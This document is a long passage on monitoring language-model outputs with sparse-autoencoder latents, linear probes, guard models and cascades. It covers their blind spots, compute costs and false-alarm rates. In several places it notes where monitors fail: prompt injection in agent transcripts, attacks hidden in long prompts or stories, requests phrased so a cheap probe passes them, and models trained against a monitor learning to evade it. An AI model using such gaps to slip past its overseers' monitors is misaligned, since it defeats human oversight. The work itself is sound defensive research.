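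The activations can contain information about a concept even when the dictionary has no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a monitor that used only the first would also flag Chicago, so the operator would have to find both latents and require them to fire together.

### One concept split among several latents

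Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary represent rarer concepts, while others split common concepts into narrower ones. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the eleven split mentions of the city equally, without overlap, a monitor using one of them would have a recall of 9%. The real latents probably overlap and cover different shares of the mentions, but one that covers only the city's bridges or its restaurants would still miss most of them.

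Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, measured splitting on the first letters of words, a concept that a program can label without error. They trained a logistic regression probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and looked for Gemma Scope latents that detected the same letters. In one dictionary, the letter L had two latents, one for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and one for words with a capital. Classifying with both latents gave an F1 about 0.05 to 0.1 higher than classifying with one. For the letter N, adding latents made little difference.

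An operator can easily repair a split like this if the captions mention upper and lower case. Other splits are harder to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues found a living-room latent that responded to English but not to French, which a caption about living rooms would not reveal. Some latents respond to several languages. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent was the most active latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of the other languages they tried.

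### General latents that stay silent

Absorption occurs when a general latent stops firing on some examples because a more specific latent fires instead. One Gemma Scope latent appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most of them but not on "short", although Gemma can spell the word and the labelled probe classifies it correctly. A latent specific to that word fires instead.

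The sparsity penalty explains why. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. Ignoring everything else, the activation vector is s + t for "short" and s for other words that start with S. Two different dictionaries can each rebuild both vectors exactly.

| Directions in the dictionary | Latent values on another S word | Latent values on "short" | Sum on "short" |
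| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s and t | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | 1.41 |

Training favors the second dictionary because its latent values have a smaller sum. The encoder can produce these values if the first latent computes max(0, (s − t)·h), which is 1 on other S words and 0 on "short". In effect, this latent detects words that start with S, except "short". Lowering the alarm threshold can't recover "short", because words that don't start with S also score 0.

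Chanin and colleagues checked that this had happened in Gemma. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as close to the probe for S as the main latent's direction, but the latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching it off made Gemma much less likely to name S as the first letter, but had no significant effect if they removed the S component from the latent first.

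They tested hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in all of them, more often in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latents don't activate at all and one other latent clearly takes their place. *SAEBench* includes a version that also counts partial absorption. By that measure, absorption increased with dictionary size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

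Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring because it causes systematic misses. For example, a latent for contact details might not fire on phone numbers because a separate latent handles them. A monitor that used it would miss every leaked phone number, however well it did on addresses. The passages on which the latent fires would not reveal the gap, since none of them would have a phone number as its only contact detail. To find the gap, an operator would have to write test sentences for each common type of contact detail.

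### Correlated concepts mixed in one latent

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes a problem with dictionaries that have too few latents. If two concepts tend to occur together and only one has a latent, training can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing some of the other concept into that latent.

Suppose two concepts have directions at right angles. The first is present in 25% of activation vectors, and the second is present only in a fifth of those. So 20% of the vectors are (1, 0), 5% are (1, 1) and the other 75% are (0, 0). Suppose also that the dictionary has only one latent, whose value is the vector's projection onto the latent's direction.

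| Direction of the latent | Error on (1, 0) | Error on (1, 1) | Average error over all vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), the first concept alone | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| proportional to (1, 0.24) | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.038 |

The second direction gives the lowest possible error, so minimising reconstruction error leads to a latent that no longer represents only the first concept. When Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on this case, the second concept's share in the latent was indeed about a quarter of the first's.

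The effect on a monitor depends on how often the concepts occur together. If insults and swearing often do, a latent for insults may pick up some swearing and give a positive score to a message in which a customer swears happily about a new lamp. If two concepts rarely occur together, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other, which lowers its score on texts that contain both and can cause misses. In small experiments, a strong sparsity penalty prevented the first kind of mixing but not the second.

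The test for hedging in Gemma 2 2B was to add 64 latents to a trained SAE and continue training it. If the old latents contained pieces of the concepts that the new latents took over, they should lose those pieces and move along the new latents' directions. The old latents moved this way more than chance would explain at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. In another trial, a new latent for stylesheets in web pages took the most from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used to link to them.

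This experiment measures how far latents move, but not how many false alarms the mixing causes. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one of the main reasons latents do worse than trained probes, but they haven't shown how much of the gap it explains. Larger dictionaries have less hedging but more absorption, which complicates the choice of dictionary size.

### Training text and random seeds

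An SAE learns what is common in its training text, so a dictionary trained on web pages may work poorly for a chatbot. The interim report *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* tested this with refusals in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from 2024. Earlier research had identified a direction in activation space connected with refusing requests. An SAE trained on web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents, and its closest latent was worse than the direction itself at steering the model's behaviour. An SAE trained on chat data rebuilt the direction better and had more useful latents for refusal.

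The experiment covered one very small model and didn't measure detection. However, fine-tuning on chat data also improved Smith and colleagues' best latent for detecting harmful requests. Agents' actions, such as deleting a backup or changing a file's permissions, could be harder for a dictionary to capture. Records of agents using tools are probably scarce in ordinary web text, so a dictionary may have latents for articles about deleting files but none for an agent deleting them. This is an untested guess based on frequency.

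Chance also affects which latents appear. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B. An operator who can't find a latent for passwords in one dictionary might find one in another dictionary trained on the same text. An operator who replaces a dictionary may also lose detectors that worked.

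### Recovering concepts that are known in advance

Nobody has a full list of the concepts in a language model, which makes it hard to say how many a dictionary misses. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by building artificial activations from 16,384 known concept directions in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, where a specific concept can occur only with a more general one. Others are correlated, and some concepts are much more common than others. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of concepts, because this is probably also true of dictionaries for real language models.

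| Detector | Labels | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latents of the best SAE design (Matryoshka) | none for training | about 0.88 |
| Logistic regression on the activations, for the 4,096 most common concepts | one set per concept | 0.974 |

The average F1 of 0.88, achieved without training labels, covers only concepts that have a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on the concept whose direction it matched best. With 4,096 latents for 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts had no latent of their own. Counting each of those as zero would lower the average to at most 0.22.

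The dictionary missed these concepts because it had too few latents, not because examples were scarce. Even the rarest concepts had a firing rate of about one in 2,000, so they would have appeared around 100,000 times in the 200 million training samples. Real training text contains far rarer concepts, so a dictionary trained on it can also miss concepts because they have too few examples.

Allowing more active latents raised recall and lowered precision, as it did for first letters in Gemma. F1 fell for every SAE design when concepts varied more in strength, because the SAEs did not reliably distinguish weak occurrences from noise.

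The comparison with labelled probes slightly disadvantages the latents, because the benchmark counts any value above zero as firing and a tuned threshold might do better. But the test also favours SAEs, because every concept in it is a straight direction in activation space. That is the assumption behind SAEs, and real concepts may not fit it. The benchmark's levels of correlation and hierarchy are also guesses at realistic ones. The 0.88 is therefore not an estimate for language models, but it suggests that the problems with latents would remain even if language models represented concepts exactly as SAE researchers hope.

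### Larger, nested and specialised dictionaries

Operators have several ways to fill the gaps, some of which need labels.

| Remedy | Mainly helps with | Extra unlabelled text | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger dictionary | rare concepts, hedging | roughly in proportion to the live latents | none |
| Nested (Matryoshka) dictionary | absorption | none beyond an ordinary SAE's | none |
| Dictionary trained on a chosen domain | rare concepts, unsuitable training text | 8 to 14 million tokens in the tests below | none, but a few examples from the domain |
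| Several latents chosen by their captions | splitting | none | none |
| Several latents combined by a classifier | splitting, some absorption | none | a labelled set per concept |
| Trained probe | any concept that is readable from the activations | none | a labelled set per concept |

Larger dictionaries contain concepts that smaller ones miss. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents about earthquakes in their two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. But training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps, so training ten times as many latents on ten times as much text takes 100 times the compute. Many of the extra latents may also be wasted, since 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired.

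Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption because their smallest nested dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself. If its general latent didn't fire on "short", nothing else in that small dictionary might make up for it. But a small inner dictionary is prone to hedging. Absorption subtracts specific concepts from a general latent's encoder and hedging adds them, so Chanin and colleagues, in their work on hedging, tried to balance the two by giving each nested dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one in the training loss. On Gemma 2 2B, this improved scores for splitting and for probes on a few latents, compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. It didn't eliminate either problem, because the right balance differs between concepts.

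Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024, *Decoding Dark Matter*) train the dictionary on text where the concepts of interest are common, rather than enlarging it.

1. Collect a small sample of text from the domain. For physics, they used about 9,200 tokens.
2. Search a large body of general text for similar passages. They retrieved 13.9 million tokens. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by words, especially when they tested the SAE on a different style of physics text.
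3. Fine-tune an existing SAE on those passages. Their experiments took less than 12 hours on four graphics cards.

They tried this on Google's Gemma 2B with an SAE of 16,384 latents. To measure coverage, they listed the ten tokens that each latent most promotes in the model's output and counted how many rare physics tokens appeared on any list. The specialised SAE covered considerably more of these tokens than one fine-tuned on general text. Results on toxic text were similar. However, a latent that promotes a rare word may not reliably detect the concept behind it, so this is only indirect evidence that specialised SAEs would help with monitoring.

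Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which lets an SAE neglect rare text. Their tilted loss over N examples is

(1/t) · log[(e^(tL₁) + … + e^(tL_N)) / N]

where L₁ to L_N are the individual losses and a larger t gives the worst ones more weight. If three common examples have a loss of 1 and a rare one has a loss of 5, the average is 2, while the tilted loss is 3.67 at t = 1 and approaches 5 as t grows. Tilting increased the share of rare tokens covered and led to captions that predicted the latents' firing better. It also made latents broader, which favours recall over precision.

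The researchers' best practical result comes from a small classifier trained to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In its training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so it mostly learned gender. When the researchers removed latents connected with gender, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0% with a general SAE and to 88.5% with a specialised one. They needed only five biographies to retrieve the specialised SAE's training text. But after they retrained the classifier, the two SAEs were almost equal, at 89.0% and 89.5%. They also used labelled data to decide how many latents to remove, so the result doesn't show what a specialised dictionary can do without labels.

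An operator who has five examples of a concept could also start training a probe, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did for spam. A specialised SAE makes more sense when the operator can name a domain, such as conversations about electrical repairs, but not the concepts in it. The domain shouldn't be too narrow. A commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses that an SAE with few concepts to learn would split them into inconveniently small pieces.

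### Combining latents and adding probes

If captions show that a concept is split across several latents, an operator can raise an alarm when any of them fires. For the letter L, this means using both the upper-case and lower-case latents. This method needs no labels, but it can produce more false alarms than a single latent. Eleven latents that each fire on 0.1% of harmless replies could together flag up to 1.1% of them, so the operator may have to raise the thresholds and lose some of the added recall.

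Absorption is harder to repair this way. Someone who searches the captions for "words that start with S" won't find the latent for "short", because its caption describes that word. A concept may also be absorbed into dozens of specific latents. An operator with labels can train an SAE probe, which finds the relevant latents without relying on captions. *SAEBench* uses 4,000 training texts per task for this. Adding a few more latents may help only a little. In Chanin's audit, five latents did only slightly better than one.

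An operator who has labels for a concept can train a probe for it on the raw activations and still use the dictionary's latents for other concepts. If a language model writes the labelled examples, most of the remaining work is checking them. But a probe can't detect a concept that the monitored model doesn't represent at the layer where the probe is applied.

### Concepts nobody thought to label

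Despite these gaps, a dictionary can reveal concepts that nobody would have put on a list, which is the best argument for using one. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that fired on a misspelt variable name in Python code. It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on typos in English prose. Someone who trained a probe on misspelt variables would probably not have thought to include division by zero.

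The same dictionaries contained latents for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code, slurs and subtler forms of bias, deception, sycophancy, and dangerous content such as bioweapons. This is good evidence that an SAE trained without labels can learn concepts related to harm. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading too much into it, since a model can represent lying without telling a lie. Similarly, a monitor might raise false alarms because a latent for bioweapons might fire on a news report about arms control as well as on instructions for making bioweapons.

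Such latents may still miss much harmful content. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each of four latents, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions. Strong activations matched the descriptions very well, and weaker ones matched less well. They found recall much harder to measure, and suspected that many other latents represent other kinds of code errors, so even their code error latent may miss a lot. For harmful requests, the most direct evidence is still the test by Smith and colleagues, where a labelled probe beat the best latent.

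A dictionary can still help an operator decide what to label. The lamp shop could run an SAE on a month of replies and list the latents that fire much more often than in the month before. If one has a caption about mains voltage, the staff can read the replies where it fires, write a definition of the problem and train a probe for it. The staff could not read millions of captions, but the comparison might leave only a few dozen.

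This search works best for problems common enough in the SAE's training text to have a latent. A new scam or an unusual way of leaking a password may not have one, and replies containing it may activate only latents for ordinary things like links and numbers. The shop therefore can't assume its replies are safe just because the list shows no problems, and should also have people or a language model read a random sample.

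## Running costs and false alarms at scale

Whether an operator can monitor all traffic or only a sample depends on how much computation the monitor adds to each token and how many false alarms people have to read. Some methods need far more computation than others. All of them have a problem with false alarms, because most unwanted content is rare.

### Operations per token

Gemma-2-9B, the model used in many of the experiments above, has activation vectors with 3,584 entries. A linear probe or a single latent uses one multiplication and one addition per entry, or about 7,168 operations per token. Running the model itself takes roughly two operations per parameter, or about 18 billion per token, plus some more for attention over long texts.

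| What runs on each token | Operations | Share of a full pass through Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One probe or one latent | 7,168 | 0.00004% |
| A student the size of seq2feature | about 11 million or less | 0.06% |
| 2,048 latents | 15 million | 0.08% |
| Encoder with 16,384 latents | 117 million | 0.7% |
| Encoder with a million latents | 7.5 billion | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B itself | 18 billion | 100% |

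If the operator already runs Gemma-2-9B to serve users, reading 2,048 latents adds less than 0.1% to the computation, so distilling those latents into a student model could save at most that much. For an operator who needs only one latent, distillation would increase the computation, because the student takes far more operations than a single encoder row. The main exception is a TopK SAE, where the operator has to compute every latent's score to know which ones stay active.

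Distillation is worthwhile when the operator would otherwise have to run a sidecar, for example because the chatbot is a closed model. A Gemma-2-9B sidecar that reads layer 20 of 42 can stop about halfway through the model, after about 9 billion operations per token. The student needs only 11 million, about 800 times fewer.

The student has a similar advantage on old traffic, because it needs only the stored text. A probe needs activations, which at two bytes per entry take up about 7 kilobytes per token for one layer, or 2 terabytes for a million replies of 300 tokens. Few operators will store that much data every day, so most would have to put last month's replies through the large model again to run a new probe on them.

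### Training and labelling

By the usual estimate, training an SAE takes six operations per parameter per token. An SAE with 16,384 latents on Gemma-2-9B has about 117 million parameters, so it needs about 0.7 billion operations per token. Producing the activations at layer 20 takes another 9 billion, so most of the computation goes into running Gemma. Training on 500 million tokens, as in the *SAEBench* collection, takes about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in total. A sidecar that reads a million 300-token replies a day performs that many operations in about two days.

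A dictionary of a million latents has 7.5 billion parameters, and training the dictionary itself takes about 45 billion operations per token. On the same amount of text, this would use as much compute as running the sidecar for about ten days, and a dictionary this large needs more text. Operators who can use a public SAE avoid all of this computation.

For probes, the main expense is the labour of checking examples. At early 2025 prices, generating 144 examples for each of 2,048 concepts would cost about $18, but checking them at one minute each would take about 4,900 hours, or roughly two and a half working years. An operator with 30 concepts would need 72 hours for checking. Captioning a whole dictionary of 16,384 latents costs about $100, far less than paying people to check the probe examples.

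Refitting every probe for each new version of the monitored model adds to these costs, but skipping it can be risky. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted difference-in-means directions for harmful prompts on four small base models and applied them to their instruction-tuned versions. For three of the models, AUROC fell by at most 0.01. For instruction-tuned Gemma-3, the base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 and caught 18% of harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 0.979 and 75% for a direction fitted to the tuned model itself. Most updates to a deployed model are probably smaller than the change from a base model to an instruction-tuned one.

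### Measured costs of probes and guard models

A separate classifier can be expensive even when it is much smaller than the model it monitors. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the prompts and replies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the cost of running the service by about 25%. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) describes a search for cheaper monitors, using models of the Claude 3 Sonnet family and about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about building bioweapons.

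Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their best linear probes did better than a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's compute, and worse than one that used 9%. They also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, sharing all earlier layers with the original. This classifier performed about as well as one that used 25% of the main model's compute, and retraining more layers brought no clear gain. For commercial reasons, they give only illustrative compute figures for these methods, of 0.1% of the main model's compute for a probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer.

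Pooling mattered more than these differences in compute. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6% of the main model's compute. Averaging over a long prompt dilutes short harmful passages. The better probe computed a moving average of the token scores, with half the weight on the newest token, and used the maximum of that average.

Kramár and colleagues found that this fix can cause many false alarms. Their monitors check prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests to help with cyberattacks. Some test prompts were close to a million tokens long, and some attacks were hidden in stories written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

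| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks in stories missed | Weighted error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99% | 48% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, maximum of moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 2% | 14% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 88% | 43% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% | 42% | 2.64% |
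| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 0.2% | 55% | 42% | 3.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6% | 21% | 2.04% |

The selected probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, uses ten attention heads to weight the tokens, and takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens. Kramár and colleagues trained it only on short prompts. An ordinary attention probe could also learn to handle long prompts if trained on them, but that training cost 22 times as much.

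On a model as wide as Gemma-2-9B, a probe of this size would need about 740,000 operations per token. That is 100 times as many as a linear probe needs, but about 1/24,000 of a full pass through the model. This is consistent with Kramár and colleagues' estimate that their probes cost less than 1/10,000 as much as a language model.

They also say their probes perform better than language models, but this depends on how they weight the errors. The weighted error above counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss, and by that measure Flash does better than the selected probe. An earlier weighting counted misses a fifth as heavily, and the probe did better, with an error of 0.88% against 1.32% for Flash. With thresholds chosen for that earlier weighting, the probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary coding prompts but missed 70% of attacks hidden in stories.

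Guard models process the text in a separate pass, which takes extra time and computation. Llorente-Saguer reports that a probe adds about 4 milliseconds to the monitored model's existing pass. The detectors performed as follows on the same English prompts.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
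| Linear probe, average over 12 models of 0.5–1.3B | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard (a probe-based detector) | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

The two best guard models use more compute than the probe but are clearly more accurate. ShieldGemma uses about as much compute as they do and misses most of the harmful prompts. The probes used only 100 examples of each class and very small models, and probes on larger models might do better. All the prompts were single, cleanly written requests, so the results may not carry over to long conversations or jailbreaks. The test included only 750 harmless prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate depends on just seven or eight of them.

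### Reading whole transcripts

When the monitored model is an agent that works through many steps, the cost of a prompted monitor also depends on how often it rereads the transcript. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the cost per transcript as

cost = k_in × (tokens read at all checks) + k_out × n × (tokens written at all checks)

where k_in and k_out are the prices per token and n is the number of answers that the monitor averages at each check. Suppose a transcript has 70 messages of 100 tokens, half of them from the agent. Reading each message once takes 7,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far after each of the agent's 35 messages takes 126,000. The operator can avoid most of this by reusing stored intermediate results.

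Pramod and colleagues tested 17 prompted monitors and guard models on about 6,200 synthetic transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. In others, a tool returns text containing a malicious instruction for the agent (prompt injection). The results below are for Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC, split tasks | AUROC, prompt injection |
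| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| The whole transcript, judging the overall intention | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| The whole transcript, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 0.985 |

Rereading the transcript therefore improved accuracy, as long as the prompt was about the agent's action. A monitor that assessed the overall intention did little better than guessing on prompt injection, because the malicious instruction also appeared in transcripts where the agent ignored it.

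Asking for step-by-step reasoning was usually a poor use of money. In four pairs of prompts on Gemma 4, it raised AUROC by 0.013 to 0.036 and made the output 49 to 80 times as long where Pramod and colleagues recorded the length. On Qwen3.6 27B, it made the output 38 to 113 times as long and lowered AUROC every time. Using a smaller model also saved money, and it harmed accuracy less on split tasks than on prompt injection. Even a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 on split tasks when it read the whole transcript, but it reached only 0.81 on prompt injection.

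Pramod and colleagues measured recall at a false positive rate of up to 10%, which is far too high for most services. At 2%, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack type in the table had no usable threshold, because the monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and too many harmless transcripts got a 10. Averaging five answers gives finer scores but can't separate transcripts that always get a 10. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered once, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none and caught only 55% of the split tasks. The difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits is a continuous score, so it should produce fewer ties.

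### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose a service produces a million outputs a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs, which is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If each alarm takes a minute to check, the service needs about 21 people working eight hours a day.

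In general, with base rate π, recall r and false positive rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Here π is 0.0001. With recall fixed at 90%, the precision depends on the false positive rate as follows.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The false positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate for about half of the alarms to be right. The table is optimistic, because raising the threshold to reduce false alarms also lowers recall. ShieldGemma's recall has already fallen to 30% at a false positive rate of 1%, which would still produce about 10,000 false alarms a day.

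How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what an alarm does. If it blocks a reply, a 1% false alarm rate means one harmless reply in 100 never reaches the user. If it only sends the reply to another classifier, the same rate may be fine.

### Many detectors at once

Running thousands of detectors costs little when the activations are available, but their false alarms add up. Suppose an operator uses all 2,048 latents of a student like seq2feature, each with a false positive rate of 0.01%. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless items that set off at least one alarm is

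1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁴⁸ ≈ 18.5%

That is about 185,000 harmless outputs in a million, although each detector by itself would have only 100 false alarms.

Real detectors aren't independent. Two latents about electrical work, for example, will often fire on the same harmless reply, which lowers the share of harmless replies that get flagged. That share can't exceed 2,048 × 0.01% = 20.5%, and would be 0.01% if all the detectors made the same mistakes. An operator can measure it by running all the detectors on past traffic and counting the flagged replies, which takes no labels if nearly all the traffic is harmless.

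To keep the total at 0.1%, each of the 2,048 detectors would need a false positive rate of about one in two million. Setting such a threshold from past traffic would take several million harmless replies. With fewer, even the highest score among them may be too low a threshold. The lamp shop's 50,000 replies were enough for one detector with a budget of 0.1%, but are far too few to set these thresholds.

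False alarms are a much smaller problem for an operator who monitors only the concepts that matter. Thirty detectors, each with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, together flag at most 0.3% of harmless items, whether the detectors are probes or latents. The operator can also divide that 0.3% unevenly, allowing more false alarms for leaked passwords than for mild rudeness.

### What a cascade repairs

A cheap monitor in a cascade can have a false positive rate of 1% because a more expensive one checks its alarms. For example, the service above could add a language model that catches 95% of the harmful items it reads and flags 1% of the harmless ones.

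| Design | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Outputs the language model reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheap monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0 |
| Language model alone | 95 | 9,999 | 1,000,000 |
| Cascade with independent errors | about 86 | 100 | 10,089 |
| Cascade where the language model flags 10% of the cheap monitor's false alarms | about 86 | 1,000 | 10,089 |
| Cascade with a lower first threshold (98% recall, 5% false positives) and independent errors | about 93 | 500 | 50,093 |

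The cascade reduces false alarms from about 10,000 to 100, and the language model reads only 1% of the traffic. The figure of 100 assumes that the two monitors' errors are independent, which is optimistic because both may wrongly flag a harmless question about poisons. If the language model flags 10% of the cheap monitor's false alarms, 1,000 remain and the precision is only 8%.

The second stage can't recover the ten harmful outputs that the first stage missed. If the two stages make independent errors, the cascade's recall is the product of their recalls, here 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. Lowering the first stage's threshold recovers most of the missed outputs, but the language model then processes five times as much text.

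Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate the cost of such a design as

cost = C₁ + f × C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless items that reach the second. Their second stage was a classifier as large as the main model, so C₂ is 100% of the main model's cost. To bring the total down to 10%, a probe that costs 0.1% could pass on 9.9% of the traffic, while the retrained layer at 4.25% could pass on only 5.75%. In their tests, both designs cut the cost of the large classifier by more than ten times without a significant loss of accuracy. The probe was the better first stage when the total had to stay below 5%.

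Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower one and flags prompts that score above the upper one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. To set the thresholds, they start with Flash classifying every prompt, then move prompts to the probe from the top and bottom of its ranking. At each step, they choose the end that adds the least error per Flash call saved. This should work better than choosing items near the median, as the high-stakes cascade did, because it accounts for where the probe makes mistakes.

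The best cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. It sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although the figure in an appendix is about 3%. Another cascade beat Flash at about 1/50 of the cost. The gain in accuracy may not be real, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers plotted results for many thresholds on the test data itself. The saving is much more certain and is of the same order as Goodfire's savings for Rakuten.

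Adding a weaker monitor can improve on the stronger one alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues saw a similar effect and attribute it to errors that the two monitors don't share. A first stage with a low threshold screens out many harmless items that the second would have flagged, and few harmful ones. They warn that this may fail against attackers, because a request phrased so that the probe scores it as safe never reaches the stronger classifier. Their test set included attacks that people had written against other classifiers, but nobody had tried to defeat these probes specifically.

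### Labels for measuring errors

Measuring a monitor's errors takes some labels, even if the monitor was built without them, but the false positive rate takes the fewest. When harm is rare, nearly all traffic is harmless, so the share of traffic the monitor flags almost equals its false positive rate. In the example above, the monitor flags 1.009% of outputs with a false positive rate of 1%.

To measure precision, someone has to label a random sample of the alarms. The cascade raises about 186 alarms a day, so staff can read them all. For the cheap monitor alone, a sample of 500 alarms would contain only four or five real cases. If it contained four, the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%, but even 2% is too low for the monitor to block replies by itself.

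Recall is much harder to measure because the missed cases are among the 989,911 outputs without an alarm. Only ten of these are harmful, so a reader would have to read about 99,000 to expect to find one. At a minute each, that would take about 1,650 hours. Collecting 50 harmful outputs from random traffic would allow only a rough estimate of recall, and it would mean reading about 500,000 outputs, or four years of full-time work.

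A small sample can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the staff read 3,000 outputs that raised no alarm and find nothing harmful. By the statistical rule of three, the share of harmful outputs among all those without an alarm could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, the monitor would have caught 90 harmful outputs and missed about 990, a recall of 8%.

There are cheaper ways to estimate recall, but each has a limitation. Staff can read more of the outputs that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common, but they won't find harmful content that the monitor scores as completely safe. They can also write harmful examples and count how many the monitor catches, but this test shares the weaknesses of synthetic training data. A language model can label a much larger sample than people can, but it is a poor check on a monitor it helped to train.

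A second monitor of a different kind can also help estimate recall. Suppose a probe finds 90 harmful outputs, a prompted language model finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. If their errors are independent, the probe's recall is the share of the language model's 80 that it also found, which is 72/80 or 90%, so there are about 100 harmful outputs in total. But both monitors probably find the obvious cases and miss the subtle ones, which would make the true total higher than 100 and the probe's recall lower than 90%.

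Operators also have to repeat these measurements, because users and their requests change, and a model trained against a monitor may learn to evade it. The share of traffic flagged may not reveal a resulting drop in recall. If the cheap monitor's recall fell from 90% to 45%, it would produce 45 fewer alarms out of about 10,000, which is less than the normal daily variation.
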